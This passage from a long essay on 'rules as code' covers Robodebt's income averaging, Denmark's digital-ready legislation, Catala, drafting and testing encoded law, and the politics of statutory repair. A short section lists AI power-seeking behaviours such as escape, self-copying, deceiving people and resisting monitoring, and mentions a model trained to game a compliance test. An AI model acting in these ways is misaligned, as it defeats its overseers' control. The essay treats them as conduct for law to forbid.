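In Australia, a mismatch between the periods used to measure income led to one of the worst failures of automated government. Under social security law, a person's entitlement to many benefits each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. The tax office, which needs only a yearly total, held records of what employers had paid each person over a year or part of one.

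From 2015 the government used the tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefit, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A computer compared the yearly pay in the tax record with the earnings a person had reported to the welfare agency. If the two differed, the agency asked the person to explain, often with payslips that were several years old. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system divided the pay evenly across the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result.

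Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work. The rates here are invented: the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150.

| | True income | Correct benefit | Averaged income | Benefit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
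| Each of 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$175 |
| Each of 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$175 |

She received A$600 in each fortnight without work, A$7,800 altogether, and was entitled to all of it. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights, which would reduce her entitlement to A$175. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 per fortnight, a total debt of A$5,525. It also applies the average inconsistently. If she really had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, she could have claimed A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was working, and the agency would owe her A$2,275.

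Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same pay all year, but not for people whose work is irregular, including many on unemployment benefit or student payments.

Under the scheme, the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

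In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no proper basis for her debt, and the Federal Court declared the same. The law required the agency to know what somebody earned in a particular fortnight before it claimed a debt, and average income cannot show that. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month and later agreed to refund what it had taken. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

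Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland who led the royal commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law. Holmes also described the distress of people who had to disprove debts they did not owe, and the suicides of some who had received demands. She recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government, with a plain explanation of how each system works, a clear way to have a decision reviewed, and business rules open to independent experts.

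Robodebt is sometimes an argument for cleaner law, but the relevant law was fairly clear. A programmer could have encoded it as written:

```
for each fortnight:
    benefit = rate - reduction(income in that fortnight)
```

Nobody had the figure this program needed, so the agency used one collected for another purpose. Redrafting the definition would not have helped unless somebody had also asked where the data would come from.

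Australia later brought its legal definition of income closer to the data available to the benefit agency. Since December 2020, benefit law has counted wages when an employer pays them rather than when the person earns them. Employers' payroll software reports payments to the tax office on or around each payday, so the agency can now obtain figures that match the legal definition much better. The earlier rule had also caused other problems. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that for many years officials had unlawfully divided up pay when a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights.

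### Denmark's digital-ready bills

Parycek writes in *Automatisierungstaugliche Gesetze* that people have discussed writing laws for automation since at least 1964. One phrase from that debate is the "hostility of legislation to machines". Denmark now routinely writes laws with automation in mind. It could learn from the failure of EFI, its national debt-collection system, which the government shut down in 2015 after finding that it had collected some debts unlawfully.

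In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be digital-ready, and they adopted seven principles. Rules should be simple and clear, authorities should communicate digitally, and the law should make automated decisions possible. Authorities should use the same concepts and reuse each other's data. They should also handle data securely, build on existing public IT systems and guard against fraud and error.

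The principle about automation favours objective criteria, such as an age or a date, over conditions that a caseworker has to assess, but it allows professional judgement where a decision needs it. The principle about shared concepts addresses the same problem as the German modules. Denmark had an advantage there because its employers have reported pay since 2008 to a common income register, eIndkomst, which both the tax authority and benefit offices can use.

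Since July 2018, a ministry drafting a bill has had to assess how authorities will carry it out and describe the consequences in the bill's accompanying notes. A team in the government's digitisation agency reads drafts before public consultation and advises the ministry on changes. Parliament can still pass a bill that follows none of the principles.

This kind of review could well have caught Robodebt, because a reader who asked which register would supply each fortnight's income would have found none. But the duty applies only to new bills, so an old definition stays unchanged until a ministry has some other reason to amend the law.

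Lise Justesen and Ursula Plesner, who study organisations at Copenhagen Business School, pointed out in a 2018 article whose title means "From discretion to algorithm" that the programme encourages lawmakers to replace caseworkers' discretion with fixed criteria. In 2022 they argued that much of this happens out of public view because it is done during preparation that looks purely technical. They have a point. If a bill replaces "unable to work" with "certified sick for 90 days", somebody with a fluctuating illness may lose a benefit, and lawmakers debating digitisation could easily miss this.

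Their research is qualitative, so it cannot measure how many decisions have become faster or more accurate. The best test would compare rates of error and successful appeals for a benefit before and after ministries redrafted its rules.

### A lawyer and a programmer at one desk

Reviewers who only read a definition can easily overlook a gap in it. Encoding the definition is much more likely to expose the gap, because a program has to give an answer for every combination of facts. Lawyers and programmers routinely do this encoding together when they use Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in 2021.

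The pair copy the statute into a file and work through it in order. Under each passage the programmer writes the code that implements it, while the lawyer explains what the passage means and checks that the code agrees. When parliament amends the passage, they can see at once which lines to change. (Whether the code or the text should prevail if they differ is a separate question.)

Catala also follows the way statutes are usually organised, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. Under section 121 of the US tax code, for instance, people who sell their main home may exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples who file together. In simplified form:

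```
limit = 250,000

exception, if the couple meets the conditions:
    limit = 500,000
```

To write these as an ordinary program, the programmer would have to take the paragraphs apart and reassemble them in one instruction. In Catala, each stays next to its own text. The program reports a conflict if two exceptions apply to the same person and the law gives neither priority, and it also reports when no rule applies. The lawyer then has to find an answer elsewhere in the law or admit that there isn't one.

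In the 2021 work, the researchers encoded the French rules on family benefits, which they called "byzantine", and found a bug in the official implementation. The mistake was in the software, not the statute, but that distinction probably matters little to people claiming a benefit. A pair working from the text is well placed to find such errors because it doesn't start from the existing program.

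In 2024, Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux analysed the Catala version of French housing benefit law and found several date calculations that the law leaves ambiguous. For example, a right that begins one month after 31 January has no clear start date, because there is no 31 February. One programming library will return the last day of February and another the first day of March, so somebody could gain or lose a benefit through a choice that no official made. Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani used the phrase "unnoticed programming choices", which fits this problem, in the subtitle of their 2023 study of the same benefit.

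Like other ways of encoding law, the method works best on calculations. A vague word such as "adequate" still needs a person's judgement. Pairs are also expensive, although a language model can now write much of the first draft. The lawyer's time is probably best spent on the parts of that draft that the legal text doesn't settle.

### Drafting the definition

Suppose a state bases its rent benefit on a person's average monthly pay over the last calendar year, and its food benefit on last month's pay. The state wants to automate both using one definition of pay.

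The drafters first collect the meanings already in use. Searching for "income" is not enough, because other laws may use "earnings", "means" or "resources". Ginsburg's team missed sections of the US Code because its word list left out "he" and "she". The drafters also need the agencies' manuals, application forms and software. Robodebt, for example, calculated income using a definition that was not in the statute. For each meaning, the drafters write down its purpose, the period it covers, and the register or document the figure comes from.

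They then choose. A definition should suit the purpose of the benefit, and the data for it should exist when the agency has to decide. If two purposes really conflict, it is better to keep two definitions under different names and share their components, as the German council proposed. Here both benefits are meant to help people with this month's bills, and employers report pay to the state every payday. The drafters therefore propose:

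"Monthly pay" means the gross wages that employers paid a person in a calendar month, as shown in the payroll register unless the person proves otherwise.

The last five words matter. Without them, a clerk's typing error in the register would be the person's legal income.

Next comes a list of who gains and who loses. The rent benefit pays $500 a month, less 20 per cent of income, and never less than zero. Its yearly value changes like this:

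| | Old definition | New definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $2,000 every month, both years | $1,200 | $1,200 | None |
| Earns $4,000 for six months of each year and nothing for the rest | $1,200 | $3,000 | +$1,800 |
| Earned $1,000 a month last year, earns $2,000 now | $3,600 | $1,200 | −$2,400 |
| Earned $2,000 a month last year, has no job now | $1,200 | $6,000 | +$4,800 |

The new definition seems better because it helps people when they have no money, but someone who has just had a pay rise loses $2,400 a year. Drafters should tell politicians about this loss before the people affected do. Politicians may decide that these people no longer need the money, or let them keep the old amount for a while.

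A table of typical people won't show how many people each type represents, so the drafters test the definition on real past cases. They take last year's decisions, remove the names, run every case under both definitions, and compare the total cost and the spread of gains and losses. Then they read the cases with the largest changes one at a time, because those often reveal something nobody thought of.

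If the files are on paper and the drafters can check only a small random sample, they can easily miss rare groups, such as foster parents whose pay is recorded in an unusual way. Caseworkers and advice charities can supply awkward cases much faster. Software can too. In 2025 Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat presented a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs, and it produced hundreds of thousands, covering every branch of the laws they tried. A lawyer still has to say what the right answer is, but only for a selection of the cases.

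Past cases have two other weaknesses. Some of the old decisions were wrong, so the new definition isn't always at fault when it gives a different result. The files also include only people who applied. They leave out, for example, someone who earned too much last year to qualify but has since lost her job and would be entitled under the new definition. The state needs tax records or household surveys to estimate how many such people there are and what they would cost. It also helps to set aside a few hundred cases until the draft is finished, because otherwise the drafters may write a definition that fits the cases they have studied and few others.

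This test would probably reveal a fault in the proposed definition within minutes. Many people are paid every two weeks, which makes 26 paydays a year. Someone who gets $1,000 each time has a monthly pay of $2,000 in ten months and $3,000 in the two months that have three paydays. In those two months the rent benefit drops from $100 to nothing, although neither the job nor the rent has changed.

Britain made a similar mistake with Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age. The software counted whatever pay arrived within a monthly assessment period. If a payday moved because of a weekend or a bank holiday, two months' wages could fall into one period and none into the next. Four single mothers challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the failure to adjust for such cases was irrational. The government then amended the regulations so officials could move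 a payment into another period.

Drafters therefore need to provide for hard cases in the definition itself. The three-payday problem has an exact solution, which is to divide each payment among the days it covers:

```
monthly_pay = sum, over all payments, of
              payment × (days of work it covers in this month / all days it covers)
```

That would require employers to report the dates of the work as well as the payday. If they don't, the state has to guess again, and it might do better to count at most two fortnightly payments in a month and accept a small loss of accuracy.

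Other hard cases have no formula, such as when an employer pays six months of arrears at once or goes bankrupt without reporting anything. The statute can name an official to decide these cases and set limits on the decision. *Digitalisierung der Gesetzgebung zur Steigerung der Digitalen Souveränität des Staates*, a German study that encodes parts of tax law, suggests representing discretion in a program as a range of permitted outcomes. For example, the state could let an official spread arrears over one to six months and have the software reject any longer period.

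The most important hard case is missing data. A program will treat a blank as zero, as an average or as a reason to stop, and if the statute doesn't specify which, a programmer will decide. For a new claim, the agency could pay a provisional amount while someone looks for the missing figures. For an alleged overpayment, the program should stop and pass the case to a person, who would have to find out what the claimant earned in each period before asking for any money back.

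## Adding new rules and keeping text and code in step

Most of the law that a café's AI assistant has to follow predates machines that can order bread or write to a landlord. Even a well-repaired legal code may have no rule on whether the assistant must tell the landlord that it is a machine. Adding such rules is the third step of the proposal. The software that applies the law must then be updated with each new rule and each later amendment.

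### Rules for AI systems

The three rules for AI systems that Johnston would add to existing law come from computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In Communications of the ACM's *Point*, Etzioni explains them and adds two more, against AI weapons and against AI that makes existing bias worse. He would have existing agencies apply all five to the uses of AI, not to research.

One of the three original rules makes an AI system subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. Etzioni wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying the AI did it. The owner, operator or manufacturer is responsible, and existing law already divides the blame among them. Johnston would reword the rule so that AI systems are subject to all the laws that apply to humans, which leaves out the operator. If the café's assistant underpays a waiter, Etzioni's version makes the café's owner responsible. Under Johnston's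 version, the assistant itself has broken the law but has no money to pay the missing wages, so a legislature that preferred this version would also have to decide who pays.

The rule requiring an AI system to clearly disclose that it is not human would be easy to automate if the legislature prescribed the exact sentence to use. Otherwise, a program can check that a disclosure is there, but not whether it is clear.

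Etzioni's privacy rule, which would bar an AI system from keeping or revealing confidential information without the source's approval, needs more work. He was thinking of devices such as robot vacuum cleaners, which make maps of people's homes that a company could sell, and he accepted that the rule would depart radically from American data policy. Read literally, it would stop the café's assistant from reporting a waiter's wages to the tax office unless the waiter agreed, although tax law requires the report. The rule needs an exception for disclosures that other laws require. To write it, drafters should first list those laws, using the same kind of survey that finds obsolete laws.

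Johnston also lists 14 actions that the law might forbid, paraphrased from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on AI systems that seek power. They include hacking, escape, self-copying, and getting more money or computing power. Several involve deception, such as lying to people, impersonating them, or resisting their attempts to monitor the system. Others include manipulating politics, weakening human institutions, taking over factories or laboratories, and directly harming people.

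He words these as bans on "intelligent agents", a term he uses for both people and machines. This wording would not work in a statute, because a ban on "causing humans to do their bidding" would outlaw employers. Even if the ban applied only to AI systems, the café's assistant would break it by asking the baker to deliver at seven.

The bans on acquiring things are easier to fix. A drafter could forbid an AI system to obtain money, computing power or access that its operator has not approved, and software could compare the system's actions with a list of approvals. No such test exists for the ban on weakening human institutions, which might even cover an AI system that helped a newspaper expose a corrupt court.

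Existing law may already cover part of the list. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's AI agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards. The outcome should help legislators see how much a new ban would add to existing law.

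### Duties that wait for the software

A new rule can cost more than it is worth if people have to comply with it by hand. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest that a legislature could pass such a rule now but have it take effect only when software can do most of the work cheaply. They call this condition an automatability trigger.

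Their example is an imaginary Act that fines anyone who exports certain AI models without authorisation. The Act covers models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. "Much easier" means a 50 per cent better chance of success, or half the cost, compared with somebody who has only the internet. Testing for this still relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford.

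The Act would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent, cost any company no more than $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could check. O'Keefe and Frazier offer these numbers only as illustrations. They point out that most AI bills control costs by exempting small companies or cheap models, while making the law's start depend on such a test would cap the cost for every company. Software companies would also know in advance that a good test would have customers.

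They acknowledge that dangerous models might arrive before the test does, in which case the Act would not be in force when people needed it. A malicious developer could also misuse the test by training a model to maximize its score.

The 1 per cent condition is also hard to meet. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, officials would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss. There may never be 300 such models, in which case the Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence or hold off bringing the Act into force. Legislators could set a date for the Act to start regardless, but then they could no longer promise companies a low cost.

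Triggers seem better suited to duties where mistakes do little harm and test cases are plentiful, such as requiring shops to report how much food they throw away. They also do little to reduce some burdens. For example, if a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, software can't shorten the wait.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that courts could presume a company complied if it properly used approved software, while letting the regulator try to prove otherwise. This would give the program's answer some legal weight, but the statute would still prevail over it.

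### Which version is the law

A government that has a rule in both words and code must choose which version is authoritative. The simplest choice is to let the words prevail. *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a July 2026 report for the Computing Research Association by Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, takes this approach. Under its proposal, agencies would gradually publish structured versions of their most important regulations and maintain the definitions themselves, with experts checking the results. These versions would support the legal text without replacing it.

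An agency can then correct its program without asking a legislature to amend anything. But a shop could follow the official program exactly and still break the law. A government that publishes such a program should probably promise not to fine people who relied on it in good faith.

James Wiles explores the opposite choice in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In his example, a company sells a robot guard dog called Fluffy, and the sales contract is also part of the dog's program. Translated into English, its terms are that Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or the company gets a poor rating. Fluffy must also stay within 200 metres, and "may use its taser". Wiles argues that if the code is the contract, developers no longer have to turn a legal document into an approximate program.

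But his code already differs from the English. It leaves out the poor rating, and it allows the taser only if a further condition is true. In one of his tests, a person is 150 metres away at night and the program does not permit Fluffy to use the taser, while the English permits it without limits. If Fluffy tased that person, the dog would break the contract under the code but not under the English.

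Both versions also require Fluffy to stop its owner from coming home late. A judge reading the English could easily conclude that nobody meant that, but would have less room to do so if required to treat the code as the contract.

Wiles does not want to put all law into code. He would start with areas such as tax, financial regulation and rules for machines, and would not encode words like "reasonable". He notes that few people are fluent in both law and logic. If code prevailed, most legislators would be voting on a text they could not read.

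*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and colleagues, describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system for controlling AI agents mainly through contracts that contain both words and code. A contract might require an agent to act "as a good agent". The attached code might make it contact its owner five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. The code determines what the agent may do at that moment, without trying to define a good agent. The words prevail if the parties later go to court, unless they have agreed otherwise.

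Blycha and colleagues would like to extend this to statutes. Parliament would enact every provision in words and attach code to those that can be expressed as rules, and the code would have only the authority the Act gave it. This division of labour is sensible because a machine needs an answer immediately and a court can take its time. It works less well for a tenant whose rent benefit a program wrongly refuses, because the tenant may lose the flat before a court reads the words. As a partial remedy, the design has a person or a language model compare the action with the words before it happens and pass doubtful cases to somebody responsible.

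A legislature could also give the text and the code equal legal force, as Canada does with the English and French versions of its federal laws. When those versions differ, courts look for a meaning that both share, usually starting from the clearer or narrower one. If a statute required action "promptly" and the program set a limit of 14 days, the shared meaning would be 14 days. The program would nearly always be more precise, so courts would nearly always follow it, and legislators who thought they were voting for "promptly" would have enacted a 14-day deadline.

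### What courts do when they differ

Under present law, a program generally has no authority of its own, and courts compare an agency's actions with the statute. That is why Robodebt's calculations could not justify its debts. People who rely on a computer's mistake in their favour may also lose in court. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court ruled that a man could not rely on a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive interest on his tax debt, because no official had decided to waive it.

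Courts sometimes depart from the literal words as well. Chaudhri and colleagues mention *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), which concerned a statute that applied certain tax-reporting rules to casinos run by Native American tribes. The statute's list of those rules also cited a chapter that imposes gambling taxes, from which states are exempt. Two tribes argued that the reference gave them the same exemption. A program that followed every reference would have exempted them, but the Supreme Court treated the reference as a drafting mistake and ruled against the tribes.

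For most law, it is safer to let the text prevail when it conflicts with the code, because courts already know how to correct text and legislators can read it. Code could reasonably prevail for something like a tax table, where the text would only describe the same calculation less exactly.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

Drafters could keep text and code in step more easily if they first rewrote old statutes in a regular style, but the new wording could cast doubt on how judges have interpreted the old words. Suppose that over 40 years, courts have decided that a landlord who must return a deposit "promptly" may first wait for a repair estimate. A drafter then changes "promptly" to "without delay", intending no change in meaning. A tenant's lawyer can now argue that the legislature must have wanted something different, and that the old decisions no longer apply.

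American courts generally presume that a restatement changes nothing unless Congress clearly intended it to. But that presumption helps a landlord only after somebody has paid for a lawsuit, and it can fail, as it did with two words the revisers added in 1874. Rewording can also mislead software, because a language model that searched for cases about "without delay" could miss 40 years of decisions about "promptly".

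When the Office of the Law Revision Counsel restates a title of the United States Code, it handles this risk by preparing a table with each draft bill that shows what happens to every old section. The bill may restate a section, repeal it as obsolete or unnecessary, or leave it out without repealing it. Notes explain the changes in wording. Programmers could use the table to match their existing code and tests to the new section numbers.

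This care takes time, and the team is small. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel (2025) had 17 people, including four attorneys who prepared these bills. The attorneys consult agencies, congressional committees and outside experts before a member of Congress introduces the bill, and a formal comment period follows. If Congress amends the old law in the meantime, they have to update the draft. According to the office's 2026 slides, they start new projects in relatively uncontroversial, or "quiet", areas of law. Follow-up bills correct their mistakes and add newer provisions. The office's website lists five titles with follow-up bills before Congress.

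Until Congress enacts a title of the Code as law, the original Acts prevail wherever the two differ. For example, from 1952 the Code omitted a provision that let banks in small towns sell insurance, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. In 1993 the Supreme Court held, in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America*, that Congress had never repealed it, so a program built from the Code would have been wrong about this provision for about 40 years.

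The Code's history suggests a cautious way to introduce encoded law. In the early 1920s the House passed a new code that would have repealed the old Acts, but the Senate objected to the repeal. In 1926 Congress compromised by enacting the Code as evidence of the law and leaving the old Acts in force. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee, added a note asking readers to "Scrutinize it. Test it." and report any errors before Congress repealed anything. A government could likewise publish its encoded rules as an unofficial version for a few years and invite lawyers and companies to find mistakes.

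### One amendment, from Act to test

Suppose the deposit rule gives landlords 30 days, and a legislature passes a one-line Act: "In section 12, replace '30' with '21'. This Act takes effect on 1 July 2027."

The first problem is already in the Act. If a tenancy ended on 20 June and the landlord still has the deposit on 1 July, the Act doesn't settle whether the deadline is now 11 July or still 20 July. A lawyer would probably choose 20 July, because new laws don't normally change the consequences of past events, but the legislature could have avoided the question with one more sentence.

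Next, the programmer has to learn about the change. Australia's federal register lets software request legislation as it stood on any date, and the United States has a similar service for federal regulations. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a register may publish an amended text after the amendment takes effect, and most registers don't notify software of changes. The deposit checker could therefore give wrong answers for days without anyone noticing.

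The programmer then finds the line that contains the limit. The obvious edit is to change 30 to 21, which is wrong, because it also shortens the deadline for every earlier tenancy. The program has to keep both numbers:

```
limit = 30 days, if date_ended is before 1 July 2027
        21 days, otherwise

complies if date_returned - date_ended <= limit
```

The old limit has to stay in the program for years, since a tenant may sue in 2029 over a tenancy that ended in 2027.

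Finally, the programmer runs a regression test, which puts old cases through the changed program to check whether any answers have changed that shouldn't have. All the dates here are in 2027.

| Tenancy ended | Deposit returned | Days | Old program | Obvious edit | Correct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 25 March | 24 | Complies | Fails | Complies |
| 20 June | 15 July | 25 | Complies | Fails | Complies |
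| 5 July | 30 July | 25 | Complies | Fails | Fails |
| 5 July | 20 July | 15 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 5 July | 9 August | 35 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the third answer should change. The obvious edit changes three answers, and the test catches this if the list includes tenancies that ended before July. However, a programmer in a hurry may assume the expected answers are out of date and change them to match the code's output. A lawyer should therefore approve every change to an expected answer and give a reason.

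The test can't find a mistake in the law itself. If the legislature forgot to amend another section that charges landlords interest from the 31st day, a landlord can be nine days late without owing interest, even though the program applies both sections correctly.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. Wiles asked GPT-4 to encode a rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. The resulting check returned "true" for everybody. Three of the four test cases called for "true", so the program looked fine, and Wiles noticed the error only while preparing his 2026 paper. In another case, GPT-4 wrote the correct expected answer beside a test, but its program returned the opposite, which Wiles also missed at the time. A good set of tests needs plenty of cases on both sides of the rule and an automatic way to compare the expected answers with the actual ones.

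*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that earlier projects mostly checked encoded law against a government's own program, a calculator or other encoded versions. But two programs can agree because they share a mistake. Records of real outcomes, such as court judgments, are a better source of expected answers because nobody used the program to produce them. The paper also reviews 61 related studies, none of which combined finding the version of a law in force on a given date with turning it into code. The deposit amendment requires both, so there is little evidence yet on how often such updates go wrong.

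### Government pilots

Governments call this work "rules as code". Blycha and colleagues trace the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales encoded its community gaming regulation, which covers raffles and similar games, and its consumer agency built a compliance tool on that code. France's public finance administration has encoded parts of its tax law in Catala. GovCMS, which provides websites for Australian government agencies, has run a pilot and is moving it to a production platform. Most projects are still pilots and concentrate on calculations such as tax and benefits.

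Some projects outside tax and benefits have chosen similarly precise rules. Chaudhri and colleagues describe how the company Symbium encoded parts of California's permitting rules to automate permits for home solar panels. Project Mandala, run by the Bank for International Settlements, checks payments between countries against sanctions lists and limits on moving capital. It also uses cryptographic proofs, which can let a bank show that a payment meets a rule without revealing all the payment's details.

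In 2026, Blycha and colleagues at Flinders University in Australia evaluated a related kind of system, which puts fixed rules around a language model that gives advice for government. The software checks the model's sources, makes it cite them, and refuses risky questions or passes them to a person. They report that all four models tested did better with the software, based on about 12,600 scored answers. An earlier study tested a simpler version on ten models. The difference in refusal rates between the models that refused most and least often fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, although language models had written and audited the test questions.

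The earlier study used a single snapshot of the official sources, so it didn't test what happened when a policy changed. A rules-as-code pilot could test this with fairly little effort by taking a regulation already in code, waiting for the next amendment, and counting how many days pass before the program applies the amendment correctly and how many wrong answers it gives in the meantime.

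## Getting an overhaul through a legislature

Lawyers can identify an obsolete statute and programmers can show that it causes problems in software, but usually only a legislature can repeal it. The British repeal bill of 2015, for example, is fully drafted but has not yet been put to a vote. Better lists of obsolete statutes and better software do little to change the reasons for such delays.

### Why repairs win few votes

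Legislators can campaign on passing a new law, but repealing an obsolete one changes nothing that voters can see and takes committee time away from bills whose effects they would notice. Ho and colleagues argue that legislatures therefore neglect laws after passing them. They do not claim that legislatures pass more laws than voters want, a common complaint that is much harder to prove.

Some old provisions also have defenders. Suppose a state makes each of its 100,000 shops buy an official notice every year from one printing company, at $10 more than the notice costs to produce. Few shopkeepers will write to a legislator to save $10, but the company makes $1 million a year from the rule and can afford a lobbyist to defend it.

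Repairs come sooner when somebody is losing a lot of money. In December 2017 Congress rewrote much of the tax code and accidentally left out a cross-reference, so businesses that renovated their premises could not write off the cost over 15 years. Tax lawyers called this the "retail glitch". Although it was a plain drafting error that was costing businesses money, Congress took more than two years to correct it. It did so in a pandemic relief Act in March 2020 and backdated the correction.

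### Fourteen requests to abolish one report

The yearly report on presidential $1 coins harms nobody in this way. The latest edition, the Federal Reserve's *Presidential $1 Coin Program* (2025), is about three pages long. Banks had told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that they had no trouble distributing the coins, and nobody had sent its Board any questions about them. The Board then asked Congress to abolish the report by striking section 5112(p)(3)(B) of title 31. It has made this request every year since 2012, 14 times in all.

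In 2025 the Federal Reserve was still filing a report to Congress on its $1 coins, a year after both houses passed an Eliminate Useless Reports Act. The Board already publishes the figures on its website, though a member of Congress might reasonably want to monitor the coins because the Federal Reserve still holds about $754 million of them, nearly 12 years' supply.

Few people, if any, would defend the coin report. It survives because abolishing it would win no votes and writing it causes very little trouble. Other reports are more burdensome. Ho and colleagues mention one on the Social Security Administration's printing operations that took 95 employees more than four months, and one under a law against trade in dog and cat fur that involved 15 employees in six offices.

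Automation could make useless duties last longer. If a language model drafts the coin report in a minute, the Federal Reserve has less reason to complain about it. The duty then stays in the legal code, and every program that reads the code has to handle it.

### A criminal code that failed

In 1966 Congress set up a commission to reform federal criminal law. Its chair was Edmund Brown, a former governor of California. The Brown Commission sent a draft to judges, prosecutors, law schools and every member of Congress in 1970, revised it, and delivered a complete new code in January 1971.

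Federal law had several hundred offences of theft, forgery, false statements and property destruction, which Congress had created piecemeal. The commission's director, Louis Schwartz, proposed defining each offence once and then listing the circumstances in which the federal government could prosecute it. For theft, in simplified form:

```
federal theft = theft and (the property is federal
                           or the theft affects interstate commerce
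                           or it happens on federal territory)
```

Gainer (2011) writes in *Remarks on the Introduction of Criminal Law Reform Initiatives* that about a dozen sections of this kind would have replaced the several hundred. The resulting text would have been very well suited to encoding in software. Gainer worked on the reform for years and also ran the Justice Department's attempt to count federal crimes.

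Every president from Lyndon Johnson to Ronald Reagan supported a new code, and in 1978 the Senate passed one by 72 votes to 15. The House Judiciary Committee did not approve a version until 1980. By then the Senate's bill had lapsed, as bills do at the end of each two-year Congress. In 1982 some senators threatened a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by refusing to end debate, and the sponsors could not overcome it. Congress eventually enacted only the sentencing part.

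Gainer blames several groups for this kind of failure. Prosecutors and defence lawyers had built careers on knowing the old statutes, and he expects many to resist any new code out of what he calls a "trade union syndrome". Legislators fear that an opponent will call them soft on crime if they vote to relax even a plainly excessive law. In *Criminal Code Reform*, testimony to a House task force, Fairfax (2014) adds that the two houses would have to move almost in step, and that courts would need new jury instructions and might lose the benefit of old precedents. He also cites an earlier account in which Gainer partly blamed public criticism based on misinformation about the code's effects on civil liberties and public morals.

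This is the view of people who wanted the code, and some of the criticism had more merit than they suggest. If one old theft statute punishes only people who know the goods are stolen and another also punishes the reckless, the drafters of a merged section have to choose between them. Either choice changes who is guilty, so merging several hundred offences could not be a purely technical exercise.

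Congress did pass a less ambitious revision of the criminal title in 1948, which left the chapters in alphabetical order by subject. In 1990, Attorney General Dick Thornburgh complained that past revisions had mostly been "rearranging the confusion". One of the changes he cited replaced "one month" with "30 days".

### A bankruptcy code that passed

Bankruptcy reform began in much the same way. Congress created a commission in July 1970, and three years later the commission published a report with a proposed statute. Bankruptcy judges disliked parts of the proposed statute and drafted a rival bill. According to *Foreword* (1977), an introduction to a journal issue on the reform, a single House bill then replaced both. Congress passed the Bankruptcy Reform Act in 1978.

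The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *The Political Economy of the Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978* that even basic parts of the Act were compromises among interest groups. One of the clearest concessions is a section that gives special protection to companies that lend against aircraft or lease them out. Ho and colleagues conclude that the Act passed because creditors, debtors, lawyers and other specialists each got enough of what they wanted. They think reformers should focus less on perfecting the text and more on giving those groups a reason to support it.

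Criminal law would have been harder than bankruptcy law to settle by negotiation. Bankruptcy disputes are mostly about money, which negotiators can split much more easily than a disagreement over whether something should be a crime. Bankruptcy lawyers and judges also had a lot to gain from a modern system, whereas many criminal lawyers expected a new code to hurt them. The people who will one day face federal charges don't know it yet, so they have no association to bargain for them.

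Making concessions to win support also has drawbacks. Each concession adds an exception to the code, so a programmer has to encode the aircraft lenders' section as well as the general rule. One compromise in the 1978 Act was unconstitutional. Congress gave bankruptcy judges broad powers but denied them life tenure, partly because other federal judges objected. In *Northern Pipeline v. Marathon* (1982), the Supreme Court held that judges without life tenure could not have such broad powers, and Congress had to redesign the bankruptcy courts two years later.

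### Too few people and too little time

Even a clean-up with no serious opponents needs people to do it. Lawyers were still cleaning up after California's court reform twenty years after their original deadline. The reform had merged different kinds of court, but the California Law Revision Commission could not simply replace the old courts' names with the new one. In a hypothetical statute allowing appeals "from the municipal court to the superior court", for example, that would create an appeal from a court to itself.

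The commission therefore had to work out what each statute should now do. The ninth part of its recommendations, from August 2022, dealt with how to classify one type of case: disputes over property seized under drug laws. A search tool would have found the relevant statute in minutes, but someone still had to decide which procedure should apply.

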